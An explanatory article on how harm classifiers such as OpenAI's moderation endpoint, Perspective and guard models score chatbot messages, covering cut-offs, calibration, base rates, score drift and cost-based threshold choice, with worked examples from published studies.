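# Harm Classifiers and Cut-offs in Chatbot Dialogue: What a Flagged Message Shows

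## How chat messages are scored and flagged

A harm classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a score for each of several kinds of harmful content, such as violence, hate or sexual material. Companies run these models on chatbot conversations to decide what to block or investigate. Researchers run them on large collections of chats to count the harmful messages, and the results also appear in court cases. The people using a classifier usually pick a cut-off, often 0.5, and count every message that scores above it as harmful.

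In an invented example, someone using a companion chatbot (an app in which the chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character) is halfway through a fantasy adventure and types, "I press my dagger to the guard's throat. One sound and you die." The app sends that line to a classifier. Unless the developer chooses to send more, the classifier gets only that line, without the forty messages before it or any note that this is a game. The classifier returns a list of scores between 0 and 1. The invented scores here are 0.88 for violence, 0.41 for threatening harassment, 0.27 for plain harassment, and close to zero for everything else. With a cut-off of 0.5, the line is flagged only for violence. A single message whose score is above the cut-off, like this one, is called a spike.

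The response to a flagged message depends on who is running the classifier. An app might block the message from reaching the chatbot or queue the conversation for a human reviewer. A researcher with ten thousand such chats would just add the message to a count.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers a free classifier that makes a good worked example because so much of it is open to view. Developers call it the moderation endpoint: a program sends it text or images and gets scores back. The present model dates from September 2024, when OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it had based the classifier on GPT-4o, one of its language models. The developer guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, lists 13 categories, which fall into six families:

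- **Harassment:** harassing language towards any target. A narrower category, harassment/threatening, requires violence or serious harm as well.
- **Hate:** hatred based on race, gender, religion, disability and similar traits, again with a threatening version. Hatred of chess players, in OpenAI's own example, counts as harassment.
- **Illicit:** advice or instructions for illicit acts ("how to shoplift"). Illicit/violent adds references to violence or to getting hold of a weapon.
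- **Self-harm:** content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Self-harm/intent covers speakers who say they are harming themselves or mean to, and self-harm/instructions covers encouragement and how-to advice.
- **Sexual:** content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services, but not sex education. Sexual/minors covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18.
- **Violence:** content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Violence/graphic is the same in graphic detail.

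OpenAI's definition of violence covers content that depicts violence, with no exception for fiction. The dagger line depicts a blade at a throat, so the flag is correct by that definition even though the line comes from a story. OpenAI's example of a high violence score is a frame from a war film.

The endpoint returns a score and a yes or no for each category, plus an overall field named "flagged", which is true if any category is a yes. OpenAI's technical reference, *Create moderation*, shows the full result for the sentence "I want to kill them." Violence (0.997), threatening harassment (0.569) and harassment (0.522) each get a yes, while hate (0.227) gets a no. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the raw scores would have given the same answer for every category. The scores come from an older model, which OpenAI shut down in October 2025 according to its *Deprecations*.

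That agreement is partly luck, because users report violence flags at scores well below 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes an image that the endpoint flagged for violence at 0.35. Another replies that OpenAI does not publish its built-in cut-offs and that they are not 0.50. In a second thread, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a customer's complaint in Portuguese that the time clock had failed to register some employees was flagged for violence at 0.356, probably because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means to hit. These reports come from users and carry no authority from OpenAI.

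So a study that counts the "flagged" field and a study that counts raw scores above 0.5 apply different cut-offs, even if both describe their method as "we used OpenAI's moderation endpoint". Developers also apply different cut-offs. The developer with the time-clock complaint decided to block only messages with some score over 0.5, which overrides OpenAI's lower cut-off. The software described in Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* rejects text that OpenAI flags and, by default, any other text with a score above 0.5.

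OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". One reason, which OpenAI gives in the same guide, is that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing. Another is that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, and it tells developers that rules built on raw scores may need recalibrating. A researcher who repeats a count a year later may therefore be using a different version of the model under the same name.

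OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer path from flag to action for ChatGPT. Classifiers are one of several automated detection tools, along with reasoning models and blocklists. After a flag, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss or escalate the case, or ban the account, and OpenAI notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

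### Other classifiers

Much of the older research on chatbots used Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun those studies with Perspective.

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sent chatbots several kinds of message, 180 of each, and scored the replies with Perspective. They labelled a reply toxic if it scored above 0.5, a cut-off they took from an earlier paper. By this measure, the larger version of Facebook's BlenderBot gave one toxic reply in 180 after pleasant small talk and 31 in 180 after openly unsafe messages. When they ran two other tools on the same replies to the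 unsafe messages, a classifier trained on unsafe dialogue flagged 48 and a list of offensive words caught 10.

Guard models, a newer kind of classifier, are language models trained specifically to judge whether text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two examples, both released for others to run. Some guard models return a label but no score, which makes it hard to apply a cut-off. *Trust The Typical* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe text, converts one model's labels to scores on a scale where higher means safer, with 0.9 for "safe", 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for a named violation. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to those scores only reproduces the label. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a guard model with a continuous risk score, and its judging prompt keeps the risk score and the confidence in separate fields. The prompt also lets an explicit refusal qualify for the lowest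 risk level, whereas OpenAI's endpoint might flag it.

The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. In one prompt from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model is given a platform's written policy and a post, and has to return the single best label and a confidence from 1 to 5. This approach is attractive because the standard is written in ordinary prose, so a researcher who disagrees with it can rewrite it. A researcher using OpenAI's endpoint can change the cut-off but not the categories.

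### Right flags, wrong flags and misses

Checking any of these tools takes human labels: people read the messages and decide which are harmful by some stated standard. Every message then has one of four outcomes. A flag on a harmful message is a true positive, and a flag on a harmless one is a false positive. A harmful message that gets no flag is a false negative, and a harmless one that gets none is a true negative. Here is an invented set of 1,000 messages:

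| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of messages that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags are wrong, despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. The flag rate, which is the share of all messages flagged, is 6.5%, more than three times the base rate.

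If the base rate increases to 20% and the classifier stays the same, it flags 160 of 200 harmful messages and 40 of 800 harmless ones, and precision rises to 80%. Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the text, so a figure from one collection may not hold for another.

A classifier's precision depends partly on how common harmful messages are in the test set. Dinan and colleagues tested their tools on 500 utterances from conversations in which people had deliberately tried to goad chatbots into unsafe language. Perspective's precision was 82% and its recall 35%. The percentages imply that 217 of the 500 utterances (43%) were unsafe, and that Perspective flagged 75 of those plus 16 safe ones. If the same recall and false-positive rate held in chats where 2% of messages are harmful, precision would be about 11%. Those rates might well not hold, since ordinary chat differs from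 the test conversations in other ways too, but the calculation gives some idea of how much the test set contributes to the high precision.

OpenAI's accuracy figures need similar care. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area summarizes this trade-off over all cut-offs, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

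| Family | Broad category | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | violent 0.725 |

The document is dated 2 June 2026, but its numbers come from evaluations OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024. The public datasets it names consist of tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, Reddit comments and other online comments, which are quite different from a long role-play with a companion chatbot.

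In every family, the classifier does better on the broad category than on the narrower ones. Part of the gap may arise because distinguishing instructions for self-harm from talk about self-harm, for example, is harder than recognising the subject. Differences in base rate may also contribute. A classifier that scored messages at random would get an area equal to the base rate, so rarer categories have a lower baseline, but OpenAI does not say how common each category was in the test data. An area of 0.950 also does not give the precision at a cut-off of 0.5, because it averages over all cut-offs.

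### Content, conduct and harm

All of these figures measure how well a classifier identifies the kind of content in a text. People also use flags to decide what someone did and whether anyone was harmed, which are separate questions. The dagger line contains a violent threat, but the user wrote it as a turn in a game. Sending the same words to a real security guard would be a different act, and a classifier that receives only the line cannot distinguish the two. The line also provides no evidence about whether anyone was harmed.

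A content score doesn't establish the speaker's conduct, even in a category that seems to be about the speaker, such as self-harm/intent. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis, and a psychiatrist placed each on a four-level scale running from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. They combined the endpoint's three self-harm scores and divided the result into the same four levels. Of the 123 posts the psychiatrist placed on the second-highest level, the combined score placed 69 on the highest. It also placed 21 of the 54 posts from the third-highest level there. They set the cut points by hand, and different ones might match the psychiatrist's ratings more closely. More fundamentally, they argue that grading how harmful a text is and grading how much danger its author is in are different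 measurements, although researchers call both "suicide content detection".

The psychiatrist saw one post per author, with no interview, history or record of what happened afterwards, and Krishnan and colleagues say that none of their results supports a conclusion about what later happened to anyone.

Police referrals raise the same problem with more at stake. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. In one case the company linked to, police arrested a Brazilian farmer over two months of ChatGPT messages in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects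 that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

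## What a score of 0.5 means

In its guide for developers, OpenAI defines a score as "the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category". People often read it instead as a probability, so that 0.5 means an even chance that the text belongs to the category, or as a measure of severity. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, for example, a developer asks whether a sexual score of 50% and above is "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt".

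The probability reading is right only if the classifier's scores match how often texts with those scores belong to the category. The severity reading is wrong for OpenAI's endpoint. A suggestive photo and a pornographic one could both score 0.9 for sexual content, because the score reflects whether an image belongs to the category, not how explicit it is.

### Confidence and severity

Here are two invented messages with invented scores. Someone who has just lost a game of chess types, "ugh, you absolute idiot", and the message scores 0.91 for harassment. Someone else writes, "I've given away my books and finished the letters. It'll be Friday, once everyone has left." This message scores 0.34 for self-harm/intent.

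The insult scores higher because it plainly contains harassing language, and OpenAI's definition of harassment has no minimum severity. The second message is harder to classify because it only hints at suicide and never mentions death or self-harm. With a cut-off of 0.5, the insult counts as harmful and the suicide plan doesn't, although almost any human reader would worry far more about the plan.

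Google's *Safety settings* documentation for Gemini warns developers about the same problem, comparing "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe. Gemini's filter blocks content based only on its probability rating (negligible, low, medium or high), so it could block the first sentence and allow the second.

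Some tools do measure severity. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for its cloud service that score each category of harm separately for probability and severity. The guard model in *FlexGuard* returns a number from 0 to 100 that rises with severity, and a strict platform can set a lower cut-off than a lenient one. A cut-off of 50 on this severity scale does not mean the same thing as a cut-off of 0.5 on OpenAI's scale.

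A researcher who runs OpenAI's endpoint on a collection of chats can't conclude that every message above 0.5 is "extremely harmful". At best, the scores show that each message probably belongs to a category that includes mild examples. A score of 0.51 is also close to the point where the classification is least certain. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 wouldn't solve the problem, because the classifier would still flag the chess player's insult and miss the suicide plan.

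Score and severity are probably somewhat correlated, because the most graphic texts tend to be the easiest to recognise. OpenAI's narrower categories, such as violence/graphic, also separate out some of the worse material. But a score of 0.9 for violence/graphic still measures confidence that the text is graphic, not how graphic it is. To call messages extremely harmful, the researcher would need severity ratings from people who had read them, or from a classifier built and tested for that purpose.

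### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, of the messages with scores of about 0.7, about 70% belong to the category, and likewise for every other score. Checking this takes human labels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error: sort the messages into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of messages that belong, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the messages. In symbols:

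ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of bin b in the category|

where n_b is the number of messages in the bin and N is the total. Zero is perfect. Here is a toy set of ten messages, scored for violence:

| Scores in the bin | Messages that are violent | Average score | Share violent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | none | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | the one at 0.60 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.27 |
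| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | the ones at 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 67% | 0.23 |

The error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.19. Six messages score above 0.5, and their average score is 0.75. If the scores were calibrated, four or five of the six would be violent, but only three are.

Ten messages are far too few for a real test, because one label can change the result. If the annotators had called the message that scored 0.95 violent, the error would have dropped to 0.15. A low error also doesn't make a classifier useful. Three of the ten messages are violent, so a classifier that scored every message 0.3 would have an error of zero but would flag nothing at a cut-off of 0.5.

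Researchers also compute the error in different ways. For a yes-or-no decision, many bin by confidence in the decision and compare that confidence with how often the decision is right. A score of 0.05 then becomes 95% confidence that the text is not violent. On the toy set, this puts the four low scores in the same bin as the three high ones. The classifier's confidence is too low for the low scores and too high for the high ones, so the two errors partly cancel and the calibration error falls from 0.19 to 0.11. Calibration errors from two papers therefore aren't comparable unless the papers use the same method.

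### OpenAI's claim, and why it may not carry over to companion chat

OpenAI used to warn developers that the "scores should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to older documentation reproduced in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum. When it announced the current model in September 2024, OpenAI said that the scores were now calibrated and "more accurately represent the probability that a piece of content violates the relevant policies".

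The phrase "more accurately" doesn't specify the degree of accuracy. OpenAI's accuracy document, dated June 2026, gives only the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, not the calibration error. That area depends only on how the scores rank the messages. If OpenAI halved every score, the areas would stay the same, even though no message could then score above 0.5.

Even if the scores are well calibrated on OpenAI's own data, they might not be on companion chat, for two reasons. The simpler one is the base rate, the share of messages that are toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on such a set, so that a score of 0.7 meant seven toxic texts for every three harmless ones. In chats where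 2% of messages are toxic, there are 49 harmless messages for each toxic one. For every seven toxic messages that score 0.7, there would then be 3 × 49 = 147 harmless ones with the same score, so a message with that score would have a 7 in 154 chance of being toxic, or about 4.5%. A message would need a score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic.

This calculation assumes that toxic messages have the same spread of scores in both places, and that harmless messages do too. The other reason is that the text itself differs, so those spreads may differ as well. OpenAI trained its classifier on a mixture of real-world data, synthetic examples and examples picked by active learning, a method that chooses which texts to label next by how much the model is likely to learn from them. That mixture is unlikely to resemble the traffic of a companion app. Calibration can also fail for part of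 a collection. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, give an idea of how much calibration can change from one kind of text to another. They built a guard model called LLaDA-Guard and tested it alongside twelve others on seven datasets. These are the calibration errors of four of the models on four of the datasets:

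| Guard model | XSTest-Response | OpenAI's moderation dataset | BeaverTails | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

XSTest-Response and BeaverTails both pair a prompt with a chatbot's reply, yet Llama Guard 3's error differs about tenfold between them. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. None of the seven datasets consists of long companion chats. Because error varies so much between datasets, the only way to learn a classifier's calibration on companion chat is to label a sample of it.

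### Overconfident moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with guard models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Each model decided whether to flag each item. The calibration error is the gap between the probability a model assigned to its own decisions and how often those decisions were right.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Among the five that Hu ranks, the error ran from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models, well behind the best of 2026, so the sizes of the errors may not apply to newer judges. (Hu also tested gpt-5.4-mini, but OpenAI hides the probabilities needed for this measure.)

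The two extremes fail in opposite ways:

| | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Error on benign items | Error on harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.730 | 0.030 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.063 | 0.310 |

Llama's overall error of 0.368 therefore depends on the even mix of harmful and benign items. In chats where nearly every message is harmless, and the harmless messages resemble Hu's benign items, Llama's error would be close to 0.73 and OLMo's close to 0.06. OLMo would then look very well calibrated even though it missed more than half of the harmful messages.

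The four guard models were better calibrated. Hu excluded a benchmark about everyday morality, which the guards were not designed for, and results where a guard had trained on data overlapping the test. On the rest, the guards had an average error of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

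Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removes much of the overconfidence. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number (the temperature) and converts the result back to a score. The researcher picks the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples. Temperature scaling cut the general-purpose models' errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama needed a temperature of 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62.

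This correction moves no score across 0.5, so the number of flags at a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same. At a cut-off of 0.7, the number could fall sharply, because with Llama's temperature a message needs a raw score of about 0.9995 to reach 0.7 after correction. A researcher who uses any cut-off other than 0.5 has to say whether the scores are raw or corrected.

An average error can also hide confident mistakes, which matter most to someone who trusts high scores. Lek and colleagues therefore measured the share of test items that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Their plot shows few such errors for LLaDA-Guard and substantially more for Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe texts above safe ones better than any other model. In a separate test on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attacks on chatbots, WildGuard flagged one prompt with 99.4% confidence.

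They also fed prompts to the guards a piece at a time. Several guards' scores jumped from low to near the maximum as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, before the rest of the sentence made the request clear. A very high score may therefore reflect one phrase more than the whole message. LLaDA-Guard was designed to avoid this by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each account for all of the text, and its scores did rise more gradually. But the formula that turns this comparison into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so in a collection where harm is rare, LLaDA-Guard's scores would need the same base-rate correction as Perspective's.

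### Probability of what?

OpenAI described the score in its 2024 announcement as the probability that the content "violates the relevant policies", but in its current guide describes it as the probability that the input contains content in the category. The probability that the line about the dagger and the guard depicts violence is close to 1. The probability that it breaks the rules of a fantasy role-play app is much lower, and so is the probability that the user means to hurt anyone, so a single score can't be calibrated for all three.

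Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, studied what happens when the standard changes and the text doesn't. They wrote three standards:

- **Appearance:** the text is unsafe if harmful language is prominent on its surface. A mild, joking or quoted word isn't enough.
- **Intention:** the text is unsafe if its author takes a harmful stance. Criticism and neutral reporting are fine.
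- **Demonstration:** the text is unsafe if it contains usable methods or details that someone could imitate. Asking for a method doesn't count.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe by the intention standard. It is safe by the demonstration standard because it contains no method, but Llama-3.1-70B classified it as unsafe by both.

Zhang and colleagues labeled thousands of texts by having GPT-4.1 rate each one on six features, such as procedural detail and neutrality of stance, and then applying fixed rules to the ratings. They then had four other models judge the texts by one standard at a time. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, all four models had matched the dataset's original labels at least 90% of the time. But on the ToxicChat texts where the intention and demonstration labels differed, the models got both labels right only 6%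 to 17% of the time. On the other three datasets, the figure was 22% to 53%.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to apply a standard written in a prompt. The model may return much the same judgement of general harmfulness whatever standard the prompt contains, and its confidence score for that judgement isn't the probability that the text meets the standard. But the labels are imperfect, and some of the models' "errors" will be cases where the rules were wrong.

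To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had five people with a background in language research judge 200 texts by each standard. On average, any two annotators agreed on 70% of the texts for appearance, 71% for intention and 83% for demonstration. The 200 texts included a deliberately high share of cases where the standards conflict, so agreement on ordinary messages may well be higher. The annotators' majority view matched the rule-based labels for 82%, 84% and 98% of the texts, respectively.

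This kind of disagreement usually disappears when a dataset's makers settle on one label per message. If three of five annotators call a message harmful, a majority vote labels it harmful. A classifier could then score the message at 0.95, the chance that most annotators would call it harmful, and be perfectly calibrated against the majority label even though two in five annotators disagree with that label. If the makers had kept the votes and trained the classifier to predict them, the score would be about 0.6, the share of annotators who would call the message harmful. Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to report this share, so that contested cases are visible.

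Jigsaw told users that Perspective defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions allowed annotators to label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave. Researchers then used the scores to study other things, including hate speech and political incivility. Changing the cut-off can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, no cut-off gave Perspective an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

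### When the same text gets a new score

A company that hosts a classifier can update it at any time, and the same text may then get a different score, which is called score drift. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented case. The researchers resubmitted RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had scored by September 2020, to Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts with scores above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

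Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A line containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. But even if an update improves the classifier, a comparison is invalid if a researcher scores one half of it before the update and the other half after.

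Pozzobon (2023), in a summary of the work under the same title, gives an example with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In the test, the model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and its figure is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all the prompts. GPT-3's published figure on toxic prompts was 0.75, but the team got 0.62 when it rescored the same continuations. A newer model with a figure of 0.65 would have looked safer than GPT-3 by the published figure but slightly less safe by the new one.

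This happened on HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models, which it had added at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' outputs in April 2023, with HELM only about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd for its share of toxic outputs. Anyone who scores chats in batches as they arrive runs the same risk, since an update partway through could be mistaken for a change in how people talk to chatbots.

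Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed control set of texts and rescoring it whenever new results come in. If the control scores have changed, everything else needs rescoring. They also ask researchers to publish the date of scoring and, where possible, the texts.

Once Perspective closes, no one will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes, so readers of many of those papers can't tell which model produced the results. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so it wouldn't have scored much of a long role-play message. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a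 new classifier with Perspective, but not to score a new chat.

Hartmann and colleagues see the same dependence forming around OpenAI's endpoint, partly because the name "omni-moderation-latest" doesn't identify a particular version of the model. OpenAI also uses a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so researchers can record which version they used. In 2024, OpenAI said that scores would be "significantly more consistent" across future models, but it hasn't yet replaced the 2024 model, so the promise hasn't been tested.

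Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use models with downloadable weights and clear versions until something better exists. Downloaded weights don't change, but a guard model such as Llama Guard also takes a written policy as part of its prompt, and editing that policy can change the scores just as retraining can. For others to be able to repeat a count, a researcher has to publish the prompt, the model version and the cut-off.

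## How to choose a cut-off

Lowering a cut-off catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. The right value depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful message compared with flagging a harmless one, so there is no general reason to use 0.5.

### The cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the standard rule. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that a message with a score of p has a probability p of being harmful, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

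(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The right-hand side is the cut-off. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 1/2. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so whoever sets the cut-off has to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one suicide plan, but doesn't have to measure the harm of either mistake on its own.

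The habit of using 0.5 comes from judging classifiers by accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Elkan notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one costs much more than refusing a legitimate one. Similarly, a chatbot could reasonably show a helpline number to someone who is probably not suicidal. The bank's best cut-off also varies with the size of the transaction, because larger frauds lose it more money. Using a single cut-off for every message in a chat means treating all misses as equally bad.

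Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan gives the example of a well-known set of German loan data, which came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two refusals must cost the same, because the bank keeps its money either way. A moderation team makes a similar mistake if it counts a reviewer's time as a cost of false alarms only, since the reviewer also spends time on correct flags. To avoid this, C(false alarm) should be the extra cost of flagging a harmless message compared with leaving it alone, and C(miss) should be the extra cost of leaving a harmful message alone compared with flagging it.

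The rule also needs real probabilities. In the earlier example, scores were calibrated on a half-toxic collection and then used on chats where 2% of messages are toxic. A message there needs a raw score of about 0.84 to have a 10% chance of being toxic. A cut-off of 0.1 on the raw scores would flag messages with a chance as low as about 1 in 440. If the scores rank messages well but aren't probabilities, Elkan advises finding the cut-off by experiment, which in practice means trying many values on labelled messages and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

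### What the base rate does to precision

As in the earlier example of 1,000 messages, precision depends heavily on the base rate. Here are the results for 10,000 messages if a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% at some cut-off:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 29% |
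| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 82% |

In symbols, with b for the base rate:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

A precision of 29% doesn't prove that the cut-off is too low. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, catching 80 harmful messages makes up for 720 false alarms, and there are only 198. The cut-off could still be too low, because precision is an average over all the flags. Messages that score 0.95 may nearly all be harmful while those just above the cut-off almost never are. The choice of cut-off should depend on the messages just above it, and with a nine-to-one ratio, the cut-off should rise until about 10% of those are harmful.

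### Other rules in use

Many people keep the vendor's default. The French AI company Mistral explains in *Moderation & Guardrailing* that it chose its classifier's default cut-off for the best performance on an internal test set, and that users can adjust it. Such a default suits users whose messages resemble the test set and who agree with the vendor's definition of best performance. Mistral doesn't describe the test set or give that definition in its explanation.

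Researchers with a labelled sample often try every cut-off and keep the one with the highest F1 score. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a cut-off of around 0.1, so testing them at the usual 0.5 understated how well they could perform.

Choosing the cut-off that maximizes F1 implicitly weights misses against false alarms, in a ratio nobody chose. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged messages plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more message with probability p of being harmful adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best cut-off is therefore half the best achievable F1. If a classifier's best F1 is 0.8, the cut-off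 is 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If its best F1 is 0.2, perhaps because harm is rare, the cut-off is 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as bad.

The rule can even lead to flagging everything. *FlexGuard* tuned the cut-offs of several guard models for three standards of strictness. Half of its test items were unsafe by the strict standard, so a filter that flagged every item would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.67%. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of exactly 66.67% on both prompts and replies, which suggests that its tuned cut-off flagged everything or nearly everything.

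*FlexGuard* also compared tuned cut-offs with fixed cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 on its severity scale. Tuning raised the average F1 from 80.3% to 81.8% on prompts and from 78.7% to 80.3% on replies. A sensible cut-off chosen in advance does nearly as well as a tuned one when the numbers on the scale correspond to written levels of severity.

Operators who worry about blocking harmless messages may limit the false-positive rate to a figure such as 1% and use the lowest cut-off that stays within it. This requires scores with enough distinct values near the top. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. With a limit of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of harmless messages, so a 1% rate produces 10,000 false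 alarms per million.

**A flag rate matched to human labels.** *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied 1.25 million news comments, of which human raters had called 7.6% toxic. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged 22% of the comments as toxic. To compare models at the same flag rate, Yue and Vance also had each model flag only its highest-scoring comments, as many as the raters had called toxic.

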